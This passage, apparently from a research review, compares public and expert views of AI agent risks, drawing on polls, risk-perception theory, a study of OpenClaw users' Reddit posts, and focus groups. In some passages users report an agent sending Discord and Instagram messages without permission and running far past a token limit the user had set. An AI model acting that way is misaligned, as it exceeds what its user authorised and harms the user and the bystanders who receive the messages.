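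Across all 71 statements, the public's risk ratings were on average 15 points higher than the experts', so only a much larger gap suggests that experts rank a particular risk too low. The gaps were much larger for laziness (29 points) and loneliness (22 points), which are both cumulative harms. Experts may therefore rank these two risks too low, but the evidence is thin. Each expert saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. The two groups also gave almost the same risk rating to a statement closely related to loneliness, that AI will reduce people's need for relationships with each other.

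The statement about independent decisions comes closest to describing an agent. The experts thought it more likely to come true than the public did, and the two groups saw about the same risk. They disagreed about the benefit, which the experts rated at 19 and the public at −10. A survey that covered only risk would have missed this disagreement, and a campaign to reassure people about safety would leave much of their objection unaddressed.

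An earlier American survey found a similar divide. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports what 400 registered voters and 120 machine learning researchers thought of 18 scenarios, from biased systems to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and a larger share of them wanted AI development to slow down. But both groups considered existential risks the least likely and the most damaging, and more than half of each wanted international bodies to manage AI risks. The 120 researchers may not be typical, because 8,000 were invited.

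Experts and the public also differ in their optimism. The polling organisation Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, reports that the experts were more hopeful about nearly every area of life, with a gap of about 30 percentage points on jobs.

### The fear of losing control

The public also has larger worries than loneliness and laziness. On balance, the public in the German survey expected AI to escape human control within ten years, and the experts did not. American polls from the autumn of 2026 show that this fear has become widespread.

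In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

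These figures depend heavily on what the question asks about. Someone asked about human survival may agree that it is concerning without having thought about it that week. When reporters asked people for their own concerns, the answers could be much more personal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to "a train of self-driving trucks". In the poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control.

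A Quinnipiac University poll also made people choose which concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% picked autonomous AI agents harming humanity. A third is a large share for a danger that sounded like science fiction a few years ago. But the question covers only agents that harm humanity, not agents that make everyday mistakes, such as booking a trip for the wrong week.

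The fear of losing control is also unlikely to reveal a neglected risk, because experts share it. The Delphi panel rated dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of frontier AI companies had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Quinnipiac's pollsters present their results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Many people probably learned this fear from experts. If so, the polls are good evidence that the public takes the danger seriously, but not independent evidence that the danger exists.

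### Why a fixed list cannot reveal a missing risk

Brauner and colleagues drew their 71 statements from expert workshops and earlier research. They used the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to make sure the statements covered the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. However, none of the statements mentions who pays when an AI system makes a mistake, so the survey could not show how many of the 1,100 members of the public worried about that.

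A survey with a fixed list can't collect ratings for a risk that isn't on the list. A large difference between two groups' ratings of an item can point to a low-ranked risk, but only among the risks listed. A larger sample makes those ratings more precise without adding new items. A ten-minute survey that asks for ticks on a scale also gives respondents nowhere to say that a risk is missing.

Survey designers can write a longer list of statements, but they can only add what they have already thought of. A longer list is also more tiring to rate. Brauner and colleagues had 71 statements, so they showed each person a random 15, which is why so few experts rated each one.

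Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting people write their own answers. They began sorting the answers with categories from their earlier study of incidents, but some didn't fit. They had to add a failure mode for requests that are too vague or mistaken for the task, such as the traveller's instruction to find "a week in May". They also had to add the harm of being punished by a teacher or employer for using AI without permission. Several scenarios put people in the position of a student or an employee, so it's not surprising that they thought of being caught, but a tick-box survey based on the original list of harms would have missed this worry.

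People have raised other concerns in open-ended answers to larger surveys. In his introduction to an interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, Wiblin describes people's fear that children who let AI think for them will never develop their own curiosity.

### What a gap between public and experts means

Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered two explanations for why the public rated risks higher than experts did. Experts might be complacent, perhaps because they have an incentive to play down risks their own work creates, or voters might be alarmed by emotive subjects such as terrorism. They called the answer "indeterminate". Researchers have argued over the same question since the 1970s, mostly about nuclear power and chemicals.

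The method that Brauner and colleagues used comes from this older debate. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators asked laypeople and risk specialists to judge the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Slovic reports in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while the specialists ranked it twentieth. The specialists' judgments closely followed the number of deaths each activity causes in a year. Wrong estimates alone don't explain why the laypeople's judgments differed, since they also expected few deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year. They also cared whether people had chosen to run the risk, whether those who ran it got the benefits, whether the damage would appear only later, and whether it could be catastrophic.

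On this account, the public and experts often answer different questions. An expert asked about risk estimates the expected damage, while a layperson also considers how the damage comes about and who suffers it. Several of the qualities of risk that Slovic describes resemble the worries about consent, accountability and cumulative harm from agents. A bystander, for example, has not chosen to deal with the agent. The company earns a subscription fee while the customer bears the loss from the agent's mistakes. Lost skills may take years to become noticeable. A severity scale based on deaths and financial losses omits most of these concerns.

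In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne made a different case for lay judgment, arguing that ordinary people sometimes know facts that experts lack. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the British government stopped farmers there from moving or selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks because their scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which hold on to it. In the peaty soil of the hills, caesium kept passing into the grass, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

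Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that the scientists had ignored what the farmers knew about their own land and animals. In one experiment, the scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral would reduce the contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would do badly in pens, and the scientists later gave up the experiment. Wynne thought the farmers' distrust of official advice was a sensible response to experts who had been too sure of themselves, though to an outsider it could look like ignorance of science.

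Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, trusts public fear much less. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, which he calls probability neglect. One experiment he relies on, by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. Sunstein also thinks that people judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, so they fear whatever was recently in the news and ignore less publicized risks that kill more people. In his view, governments should respect the public's values but not its mistakes about facts.

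Slovic, with the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others, replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that values and beliefs about facts are not easy to separate, because people's ideas of a good society influence which dangers they believe in. Someone who distrusts big business, for instance, will more readily believe that a factory is poisoning a river. If officials treat such beliefs as errors and hand the decision to experts, they also remove a disagreement about values from democratic debate. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that a person's outlook may explain a false belief without making it less false.

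Harry Collins and Robert Evans responded to Wynne's case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They agreed that the scientists should have listened to the farmers, but pointed out that the farmers were specialists in hill sheep, with a lifetime of experience and no certificates. The case is therefore a good reason to consult people who know a subject from practice, but a weak reason to defer to the public at large.

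The AI surveys contain evidence for both sides. Brauner and colleagues concede that their short statements captured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgments. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended strongly to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts). Some developments are surely both useful and dangerous, so a general liking or dislike of AI seems to have influenced every answer, as Sunstein would expect. On the other hand, if fear came mainly from ignorance, it should fade as people learn more. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risk in it, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more.

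Sunstein's objection is strongest against worries that are vivid and depend on a probability, such as the 73% who fear for human survival. That figure is weak evidence of how likely the disaster is, and the arguments of people who study the question are a better guide. His objection is weaker against the question of who pays when an agent buys the wrong ticket. People don't dread a nonrefundable fare, and the question needs an answer even if the mistake is rare. Collins and Evans's point also suggests whom to ask. Someone who has let an agent manage their calendar and email for months may, like the farmers, have seen it fail in ways its developers have not. A national poll gives that person's answer no more weight than anyone else's.

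## What users of one AI agent wrote on Reddit

People who have used the AI agent OpenClaw have written thousands of posts about it on Reddit. Unlike most surveys of the public, which cover AI in general, these posts are about an agent.

OpenClaw is an open-source program that became popular in early 2026 and runs on the user's own computer. The user connects it to a language model and gives it standing access to files, calendars and messaging apps. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a typical request for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. The agent reads the messages on Slack or WhatsApp, writes the list, and may then schedule the meetings and send the follow-up messages itself.

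In September 2026, researchers published an analysis of what OpenClaw's users wanted from it and whether they got it. The analysis used Value Sensitive Design, an approach to studying how technology supports or frustrates the things people care about, such as privacy. The researchers did not search for risks, so a worry appears in the results as a value that the agent failed to satisfy.

### From 1.1 million posts to 73,093

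The researchers started with 1,100,308 posts and comments, both of which they call "posts". They used a language model to find and sort the ones in which people described their own experience.

| Step | Posts remaining | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1,100,308 | |
| First screening | 187,479 | Second-hand posts, and posts too thin or unclear to classify |
| Full coding | 73,797 | More posts of the same kinds, and posts for which the model gave incomplete answers |
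| Match to one of 21 values | 73,093 | 704 posts to which the model had given a value of its own |
| Consequence for the user | 44,767 | Posts that mentioned no consequence |

About one post in 15 reached the main analysis. For each, the model labeled the value that mattered most, the part of the agent involved, whether the agent had met the value, and any consequence the author mentioned, such as lost time. It also had to copy a passage that supported all of these labels, so that a person could check them. For example, someone who writes "I am an absolute beginner and do not know where to start" has an unmet need for universal usability, which means that people of all abilities can use the product. The author mentions no consequence, so that field stays empty.

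The model labeled a value "unmet" if the agent had violated it, if something merely threatened it, or if the user was asking for a feature that didn't exist. A wish for clearer logs and a wiped hard drive therefore each count as one unmet value.

The 704 posts that did not fit the list of 21 values may be the most useful ones for finding missing risks. Brauner and colleagues could not discover a worry outside their 71 statements. In the Reddit study, the model could name a new value, but the researchers had no documented way of matching new values to the list and left those posts out. These posts are less than 1% of those coded, so omitting them hardly affects the percentages, but a neglected danger could easily be this rare.

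The requirement for first-hand experience also removed many general fears. A Reddit user's question about who pays when an agent books the wrong flight would stay in the data only if the user connected it to their own agent.

### How reliable the labels are

Two people checked the model's labels on 400 posts. They agreed with each other about the value in 90.9% of the relevant posts, and the model's choice matched a checker's decision 94.3% of the time. Both figures would probably have been lower if the checkers had worked from the text alone, but they saw the model's label before deciding and could accept it by leaving a cell blank.

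The model also did poorly on rare values, despite its high average. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, reflects both how many of the posts given a label deserve it and how many of the posts that deserve the label were given it. The model's F1 score for values was 0.937 when common values counted for more, but 0.635 when all values counted equally. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the calculation treated differently worded corrections as different labels. Still, the researchers advise caution about the small categories.

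In a trial on 50 posts, the model that did the first screening found only 78% of the relevant ones, though 90% of those it kept were relevant. If the trial was typical, the screening discarded about a fifth of the relevant posts, and nobody knows whether it missed some worries more often than others.

### What users wanted and whether they got it

Five of the 21 values account for 70.8% of the posts. Autonomy and dependability were almost level at the top, with 19.9% and 19.8% of posts. Another 14.0% were mainly about affordability, and 8.9% were about resource stewardship, which means using computing power in proportion to the task. Universal usability came fifth, at 8.3%. Four values had fewer than 250 posts each. Users mostly wrote about whether the agent worked, what it could do for them and what it cost.

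The researchers sorted the values into six groups. The agent met the user's main value in 54.6% of posts overall, but this rate varied widely between groups.

| Group | Values | Share met | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Autonomy, human welfare, calmness | 77.3% | 60.3% |
| Reviewability | Transparency, meaningful human control, accountability, informed consent | 53.9% | 60.4% |
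| Affordable operation | Affordability, resource stewardship, environmental sustainability | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| Dependable operation | Dependability, trust, repairability | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Bounded reach | Security, privacy, identity, property ownership, data sovereignty, contextual integrity | 44.4% | 55.2% |
| Equitable access | Universal usability, freedom from bias | 42.8% | 51.6% |

The last column is there because some parts of the agent disappoint users whatever they care about. In posts about planning, the agent met the user's value 81.3% of the time, but in posts about resource accounting (what a task consumes and costs) it did so only 35.3% of the time. The expected share is what a group would score if each of its posts did as well as the average post about the same part of the agent. If half of a group's posts were about planning and half about resource accounting, the expected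 share would be

(0.5 × 81.3%) + (0.5 × 35.3%) = 58.3%.

Bounded reach, which concerns what the agent can access, fell furthest below its expected share. The comparison is less informative for affordable operation because that group contains 96.1% of all the posts about resource accounting, so the calculation largely compares the group with itself.

The autonomy score also needs careful interpretation. The researchers defined autonomy as people's ability to pursue their own goals, including by handing work to an agent, so a user who was delighted to delegate a whole job counted as having their need for autonomy met. An expert worried about "loss of human agency", one of the 24 risk categories in the Delphi study, might see the same post as a warning sign.

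Satisfaction varied even more with the consequence that users described.

| Consequence | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Resource burden: money and computing used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Supervision workload: watching and checking | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk exposure: harm reported or clearly expected | 1,026 | 10.7% |

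People rarely mention a risk to their data unless something is wrong, so a low score in the last row is almost inevitable and doesn't mean that OpenClaw endangers nine users in ten. The number of posts is more informative. About 4,500 posts describe an unmet value together with a burden on money or computing, roughly five times as many as describe an unmet value together with exposure to risk.

### Access, hidden charges and approval requests

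To learn how users described these problems, the researchers read 240 excerpts, 20 for each of the two most common consequences in each of the six groups. One researcher labelled and grouped the excerpts and discussed the groupings with the others. The findings below are therefore good evidence of how some users think, but they don't show how many users agree.

Users saw the access they had granted as a problem even before it led to any damage. Risk exposure was the most common consequence in the bounded reach group, at 719 of 2,425 posts, yet most of these users hadn't lost anything. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another found that anyone else on the same system could read the file containing OpenClaw's settings and access tokens.

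For these users the exposure was already a loss, much as someone who has mislaid a house key may pay for new locks although nobody has broken in. Specialists tend to see it differently. Engineers who study dependable computing regard a fault as dormant until it produces an error, and security researchers judge it by what an attacker could do with it. Since no incident occurred, an incident database would not include these users' cases.

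At least one of these fears was well founded. A user complained that OpenClaw's default settings left its control panel open to anyone who found the computer's internet address. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which found over 15,200 OpenClaw control panels exposed online because of that default. Specialists knew about the problem and had it on their lists, but that did little to help people who had installed the program without changing the settings.

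Other users kept giving the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number for it and access to a debit card. Others ran the agent on a rented server so they could benefit from it without exposing their personal files. In posts from the bounded reach group about how well the agent did its task, it met the user's value 76.4% of the time, often within limits the user had set beforehand.

The second finding is that users objected to paying for activity they hadn't requested and couldn't see. They seldom objected to the price itself. One found they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". Sonnet is one of Anthropic's language models, and a heartbeat is a routine check, in this case every half hour, for whether the agent has anything to do. Another user's agent used 2.88 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill by, in half an hour of simple jobs such as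 playing a song.

One user tried to control such costs with an alert and a limit at 40,000 tokens. The agent still sent more than 100,000 tokens with a message, even when the user typed only the word "test". A single charge like this is small and becomes a serious loss only when repeated, and the bill didn't show which action had caused it. Most users who solved the problem switched to an option with predictable costs, such as a monthly plan or a model on their own machine. The researchers recommend a spending ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, since an alert comes only after the money is spent.

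Approval requests were a burden for the OpenClaw users who had to deal with them, although most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted a system that asks first when the stakes are high. One user wanted to stop a computer from requesting "permissions to do things I am asking it to do". Another ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where "the approval dialogs never actually appear". A third thought a job was done, but it had stalled waiting for approval of an action already on the allowed list.

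These users accepted some forms of control. One had an agent send marketing messages under a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and was content with the result. Users also liked being able to read a log afterwards. They objected to having to answer in the middle of a task, especially if they had already made the decision. Across all six groups of values, most posts about supervision described the agent failing to meet the user's value. The researchers conclude that supervision in any form is a burden that comes with delegating. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because few people post to say that watching an agent was easy.

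The researchers suggest that an approval should last for as long as the user is asking for the same kind of thing. This would spare people the repeated questions, but a lasting approval is a form of standing access, which is what worried the users in the bounded reach group. Asking more often is also risky, because a user who expects the tenth request to be as pointless as the previous nine may approve the wrong week in Lisbon without reading the request.

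### Why few posts are about accountability or consent

The reviewability group covers accountability, informed consent, transparency and meaningful human control, and accounts for roughly 7,100 posts, about a tenth of the total. The first two make up little of that. People checked 400 posts by hand, of which about 330 were usable, and the two checkers never agreed on an example of either value. If those posts were typical, each value is unlikely to be the main subject of more than about 1% of posts, or some 700 of the 73,093. Without agreed examples, the check also provides no evidence of how well the model recognises either value.

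The coding rules partly explain this. They define accountability as the ability to trace an action to a person or institution that can answer for it, and do not mention compensation. A request for a refund for a wasteful task would probably have counted under affordability, and a complaint about a file the agent had ruined under dependability or repairability. Each post could also count towards only one value. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a study based on interviews, allowed several concerns per interview because people tended to voice more than one. A similar rule for the Reddit posts would have captured accountability where it was a person's second complaint.

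OpenClaw itself is probably another reason. The traveller who books through a company's agent can at least argue that the company should pay. A person who has downloaded an open-source program, chosen a model for it and written its instructions has nobody obvious to blame. One user wrote that they would be the "fall guy if something bad were to occur", since the language model doesn't really make a choice. Users of commercial agents would not have to accept that answer to the question of who pays.

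The same is true of consent. OpenClaw's users installed it on purpose, so their complaints about consent concern settings, as when one user asked "why were the AI features ON by default". People whose messages the agent reads or answers without their agreement have the strongest objection, but they have no reason to post about using OpenClaw.

For these reasons, the low counts are a poor measure of how much people care about accountability and consent in general. They do suggest that neither was a leading complaint among people who run their own agent, because even these rules would have picked up more mentions if either had been.

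### Other questions, other harms

Three other teams have studied Reddit posts for different purposes. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for security problems in OpenClaw in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied how the first people to discuss OpenClaw wrote about overseeing it in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) looked at psychological harm, mostly from chatbots rather than agents, in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*.

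| Study | Text analysed | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw values study | 73,093 first-person posts | Autonomy, 19.9% of posts |
| Akhond and colleagues | 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports from developers' records | Weak control of access, 35.3% of weaknesses |
| Shi and DiFranzo | 350 discussions in an OpenClaw forum | Human control, 54.6% of discussions |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,185 posts from two forums about AI harm | Difficulty regulating one's own use, 38.6% of posts |

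Akhond and colleagues started with more than 25,000 posts written on 13 forums between January and July 2026. Two language models screened them, and both flagged 1,218 as possibly relevant. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern, less than 1% of the original posts. They added 180 reports from GitHub, the site where OpenClaw's developers publish its code and track faults.

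Next they matched each problem to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. Since one report could describe several flaws, they found 521 in all. The most common after access control were exposure of sensitive information (18.4%), failure to separate untrusted content from instructions (16.7%) and running unsafe add-ons or other code (11.7%). Poorly protected passwords and keys made up 6.7% and network settings 4.2%. Uncontrolled use of resources and poor monitoring each made up 3.5%.

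One user reported that after they connected OpenClaw to some messaging apps, it "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission. Akhond and colleagues classified this as an access control problem, which is the right description for a programmer because it identifies what to fix. But the user was also complaining about consent, and the catalogue of software flaws has no category for consent or for the people who received the messages.

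Money also makes up a smaller share of the weaknesses than of the posts in the values study. In another report, an agent got stuck repeating a failed step and used about 2 million tokens in six hours while its owner slept. This is among the 3.5% of weaknesses that concern resources. In the values study, affordability and resource stewardship were the main subject of 22.9% of posts. The two percentages count different things, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Users can resent any high bill, but it is a security matter only if a software flaw caused it.

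The figure of 162 is also a minimum. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but a sample of that size could contain no relevant posts even if 1.5% of the rejected ones were relevant. Nearly 24,000 posts did not pass the filter, and 1.5% of them would be more than 350, over twice as many as the study includes.

The replies to the 162 posts contained 543 pieces of advice. The most common was to limit what the agent can access (27%). 10% of the advice was about human approval, so some users recommend the approval requests that others find tiresome. Akhond and colleagues think people give each other this advice because the product lacks safeguards it should have had from the start.

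In the table, over half the discussions in the forum r/openclaw fall under human control, but this result depends heavily on the method. Shi and DiFranzo used software that groups discussions by the words that tend to occur together, and settled on three topics. One analyst then gave each topic one of six labels related to oversight, so no more than three labels could appear. Security and privacy was missing from this joint comparison because of the number of topics, although people did write about it. When the researchers analysed each forum separately, it collected the most upvotes of any theme in r/moltbook, a forum about a social network for AI agents.

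"Human control" also meant different things in the two forums. Users of r/openclaw wrote about permissions, limits and ways to undo mistakes, while users of r/moltbook asked whether they could trust what an agent said and who was responsible for it. Accountability therefore came up more among people watching agents talk than among people running one. The discussions date from the forums' first week or so, and the agents and their users may have changed since.

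In the posts that Zhu and colleagues examined, one person had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Others wrote about relapsing after they had tried to stop, or about losing a "virtual companion" when a company changed its product. The researchers sorted the posts into 14 themes and five broader dimensions. The largest dimension was difficulty with self-regulation, and about half of its posts were about recovery, support or ways of coping.

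It is hardly surprising that dependency came first, because one of the two forums was r/ChatbotAddiction. The other, r/AIDangers, attracts people who fear what AI may do to society, and the theme of existential risk and loss of control came to 12.3%. A different mix of posts from the two forums could have changed the ranking. The counts by theme add up to only 1,185, although the researchers collected 2,428 posts, so the percentages seem to cover about half of the material.

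None of the 14 themes is about the cost of using AI, which is understandable, since someone struggling to give up a chatbot has more pressing concerns. None of the 21 values in the OpenClaw study is about dependence on AI. That gap is more worrying, because an agent's users could become dependent on it too. One OpenClaw user asked at what point a person whose agent reads their email and makes their decisions stops "being the one in control". The model classified this as trust calibration, meaning how far someone relies on an agent and whether that reliance is justified. The researchers drew no conclusions from that category, since a post can't show whether the trust was justified.

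### Who is missing from the posts

The OpenClaw posts come from the agent's first few months of public use. People who installed it then had to be comfortable with technical work, and some were building tools for clients or selling services around it. Many are therefore closer to the uncertified specialists that Collins and Evans described than to laypeople. Their expertise makes their reports of failures more credible, but it also makes their sense of what is normal less typical. Someone who knows how to isolate an agent on a rented server may see an open control panel as a nuisance, and someone who doesn't know the panel exists will never complain about it.

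Reddit's users are unrepresentative of the public, and the 19.9% of posts about autonomy do not show that 19.9% of users care about it most, because some people post more than others. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of a forum about OpenAI's chatbot, covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 people, about one and a half posts each. The OpenClaw researchers cannot calculate this average because they had no stable record of who wrote what. A few hundred enthusiasts could have written a large share of their 73,093 posts, and the study's narrow margins of error do not account for this possibility.

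Some posts may not be sincere. The researchers told the model to set aside promotions unless they contained a specific opinion, but two of the quotations they chose as typical sound like advertisements for the same OpenClaw-based product. In one, the poster says eight hours of weekly work shrank to 45 minutes. If there are many such posts, they would make the agent look more successful than it is, especially in the group about autonomous operation.

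Bystanders appear only in other people's stories. Fortune (2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get his clothes dry-cleaned. The agent arranged the collection with the cleaner by email, watched for it through a doorbell camera and told the man when it had happened. The job went well for him. Fortune does not report the cleaner's side, including whether they knew they were writing to a machine, or whether the person who came to the door knew an agent was using the camera. A study of posts by the agent's users would leave out the cleaner. The closest thing to a bystander's own account is one of the posts about AI dangers, by someone who could not "reach a human" at an institution and feared a future at the mercy of "apathetic AI agents".

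People who don't use agents are missing too, apart from a few who gave up during installation and wrote about that. Some of the rest may have no interest in the technology or no spare computer for it, but others may have stayed away because they feared what an agent would do with their email or money. The stronger such a fear is, the less likely it is to appear in a collection of first-person accounts, because people who refuse to install an agent can't describe using one.

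## Focus groups and open questions about AI assistants

Focus groups and open survey questions can reach people who have never used an agent and let them answer in their own words. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025) reports on five focus groups, one with experts and four with potential users. They discussed an assistant that makes privacy decisions for its user, such as whether to accept a website's cookies.

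### An assistant that consents for its user

The assistant, TamagotchIA, was imaginary. Participants heard that it would learn from users' behavior as well as their stated preferences. It would be an agent with standing access, since it would keep answering companies' data requests on the user's behalf.

The 11 or 12 experts (the article gives both numbers) met in May 2023 for about 90 minutes. Eight of them worked in law. The 26 potential users met in April 2024, in four groups, for about an hour each. The researchers recruited them at the law faculty of a Dutch university, partly by having participants bring in people they knew, and 11 of them had taken a course in data protection law. These users were far from representative of the public and probably differed less from the experts than users usually would.

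Experts and users both liked the time the assistant would save, wanted it to explain its decisions and distrusted large technology companies as its provider. On accountability, the experts wanted clear rules on who is responsible when the assistant's decision harms its user, and the users wanted to be able to take the developer to court. Their concern is similar to the traveller's question about the wrong ticket, but here the experts raised it too.

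The table shows where the two sides differed.

| Subject | Experts | Potential users |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | People may rely on the assistant so much that refusing it stops being realistic | Not among their themes |
| Effects on other people | Choices that suit one person may harm the group's privacy | Not among their themes |
| Enforcement | Unclear how it would work; perhaps class actions | Not among their themes |
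| Deletion | Not among their themes | A "kill switch" that gets a user's data deleted quickly |
| Concentration | Not among their themes | One assistant could control everyone's information and treat other views of privacy as illegitimate |
| Price | Free, like public healthcare | Mostly in favour of a paid version alongside a free one |

The experts raised the cumulative harms in the first two rows, which counts against the idea that ordinary people are especially alert to damage that builds up slowly. Some users objected to paying for the assistant because they had clicked through privacy pop-ups for years without noticing any bad consequences, but a person suffering a cumulative harm would have the same experience.

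But the experts and users answered different questions. The experts had to name three features the assistant must have, three it must not have and three that would be nice to have. Two of the user groups discussed who should provide the assistant and what information it could use. The other two also discussed the provider, but most of their questions came from a standard model of why people adopt technology, including whether the assistant would be enjoyable, what it should cost and whether using it could become a habit. In that model, habit is a reason to keep using a product, so the question was unlikely to prompt worries about dependence. Only these two groups were asked about price, which may be why users gave figures from €0.99 to €15 a month.

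One researcher coded all the transcripts, and Xu and colleagues report themes without counts, so a row in the table could be based on a remark by one or two people.

Participants also said that the assistant should not decide anything without their approval. Such approval requests would bring back most of the interruptions the assistant was supposed to remove. OpenClaw users on Reddit who had to answer them often resented them, while people who only imagine an agent seem to expect to want them. Focus groups about an imaginary product are therefore better evidence of what people fear losing than of which controls they would tolerate.

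The most precise worry about consent came from users who had taken a course on data protection law. They doubted that an assistant's "yes" would count as the user's valid consent under the EU's GDPR. If they are right, a company could collect data based on permission that no person gave. This worry is close to a threat model, but it owes a lot to that course.

### What 200 Americans wrote

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults online in April 2026 for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*. "Socially intelligent" agents recognise people's emotions and behaviour and respond appropriately. The survey defined "AI agent" broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots and robot vacuum cleaners, so many of the answers are about AI in general.

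Participants described any concerns about the risks or harms of these agents, or wrote that they had none. Two researchers developed a list of codes from 20 answers and tested it on another 30. A language model then coded the rest. On the test answers, the model agreed closely with the two researchers (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). An answer could receive several codes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

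| Concern | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Less or poorer human connection | 16.5% |
| Data privacy | 16.5% |
| Overreliance | 14.0% |
| Misuse of collected data | 11.5% |
| Accountability and governance | 10.0% |
| Manipulation | 10.0% |
| Incorrect responses | 10.0% |
| Lost jobs | 9.5% |
| Overestimating the agent's social understanding | 8.0% |
| Weaker human abilities | 4.0% |
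| Overestimating the agent's competence at tasks | 3.5% |
| Discomfort with robots | 2.0% |

Loss of human connection and overreliance, both cumulative harms, are near the top of the table, but the survey had primed participants to mention them. Before the open question, participants rated 12 scenarios set in homes and hospitals, such as a robot that notices when someone is overwhelmed with work and suggests a break. None of the scenarios involved spending money, and no code covers financial loss. A survey that included scenarios with shopping agents would surely have produced a different table.

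Accountability came up in 10% of answers, a larger share than in the University College London survey of AI researchers, but respondents to that survey named only their greatest worry. The American study's accountability code also covers any lack of oversight or regulation. In the answer that Mathur and colleagues chose to illustrate the code, the respondent complains that AI has no ethical guardrails, which is a wish for rules beforehand rather than compensation afterwards.

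There is no code for consent, although at least one participant, who found human-controlled robots in the home frightening, wrote, "I wouldn't really consent to that kind of access to my home". The answer was coded under data privacy and discomfort with robots. Both labels are reasonable, but the table alone doesn't show that anyone mentioned consent.

The scenarios have a similar gap. Participants were keenest to use a chatbot that alerts them when an elderly parent falls. They answered as the son or daughter who would receive the alert, and the parents being monitored might have been less keen.

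The 73 people who reported no concerns make up the largest group in the table. Some were enthusiastic, and one looked forward to a time when these agents "can help even more". But people who report no concerns may still object to some of the things an agent could do. In a later question, participants ticked the kinds of data that a robot in their home could use and store. Only 46 of the 200 ticked continuous recording of speech, even for a robot that worked without a human operator and kept the data in the home. So at least 27 of the 73 did not tick it, though some of them may have skipped the question.

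People were less willing to share data with a robot when a human controlled it. If the data was stored in the home, 76.5% would let an autonomous robot record their speech while they were talking to it, compared with 66.0% for a robot that a person controlled remotely. Someone at home may see a human overseer as another stranger listening, even though people often ask for human oversight of AI.

### Guests, parents and teenagers

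An agent at home usually deals with several people, and only one of them may have set it up. In *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, Luria, Zheng and colleagues (2020) discussed this with 18 families (54 people) in Pittsburgh. They visited each family for about 90 minutes and read out short illustrated stories in which a household shares one agent. They wanted to know, for example, what the agent should do if a teenager asks it to lie to the parents about having studied. At the time, most people used their smart speakers for timers, music and the weather, so the families were imagining abilities that agents have since acquired.

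The families worried that guests might learn too much from the agent, and that it might learn too much about them. One parent feared that a neighbour could find out when she was available. One child thought it wrong for an agent to go through a guest's history, since it might contain something the guest "doesn't need people to know". The child's worry is about the consent of bystanders, but it came from the agent's owners because the study included no guests.

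Parents and children mostly agreed that parents should have more access than their children. Children aged 12 to 14 accepted this readily, while older teenagers were more likely to want equal access. Many parents felt that reading everything would be invasive but admitted they would probably look. One described the choice as "damned if you do and you're damned if you don't". The teenagers spoke with a parent in the room, so some may have objected more strongly than they said.

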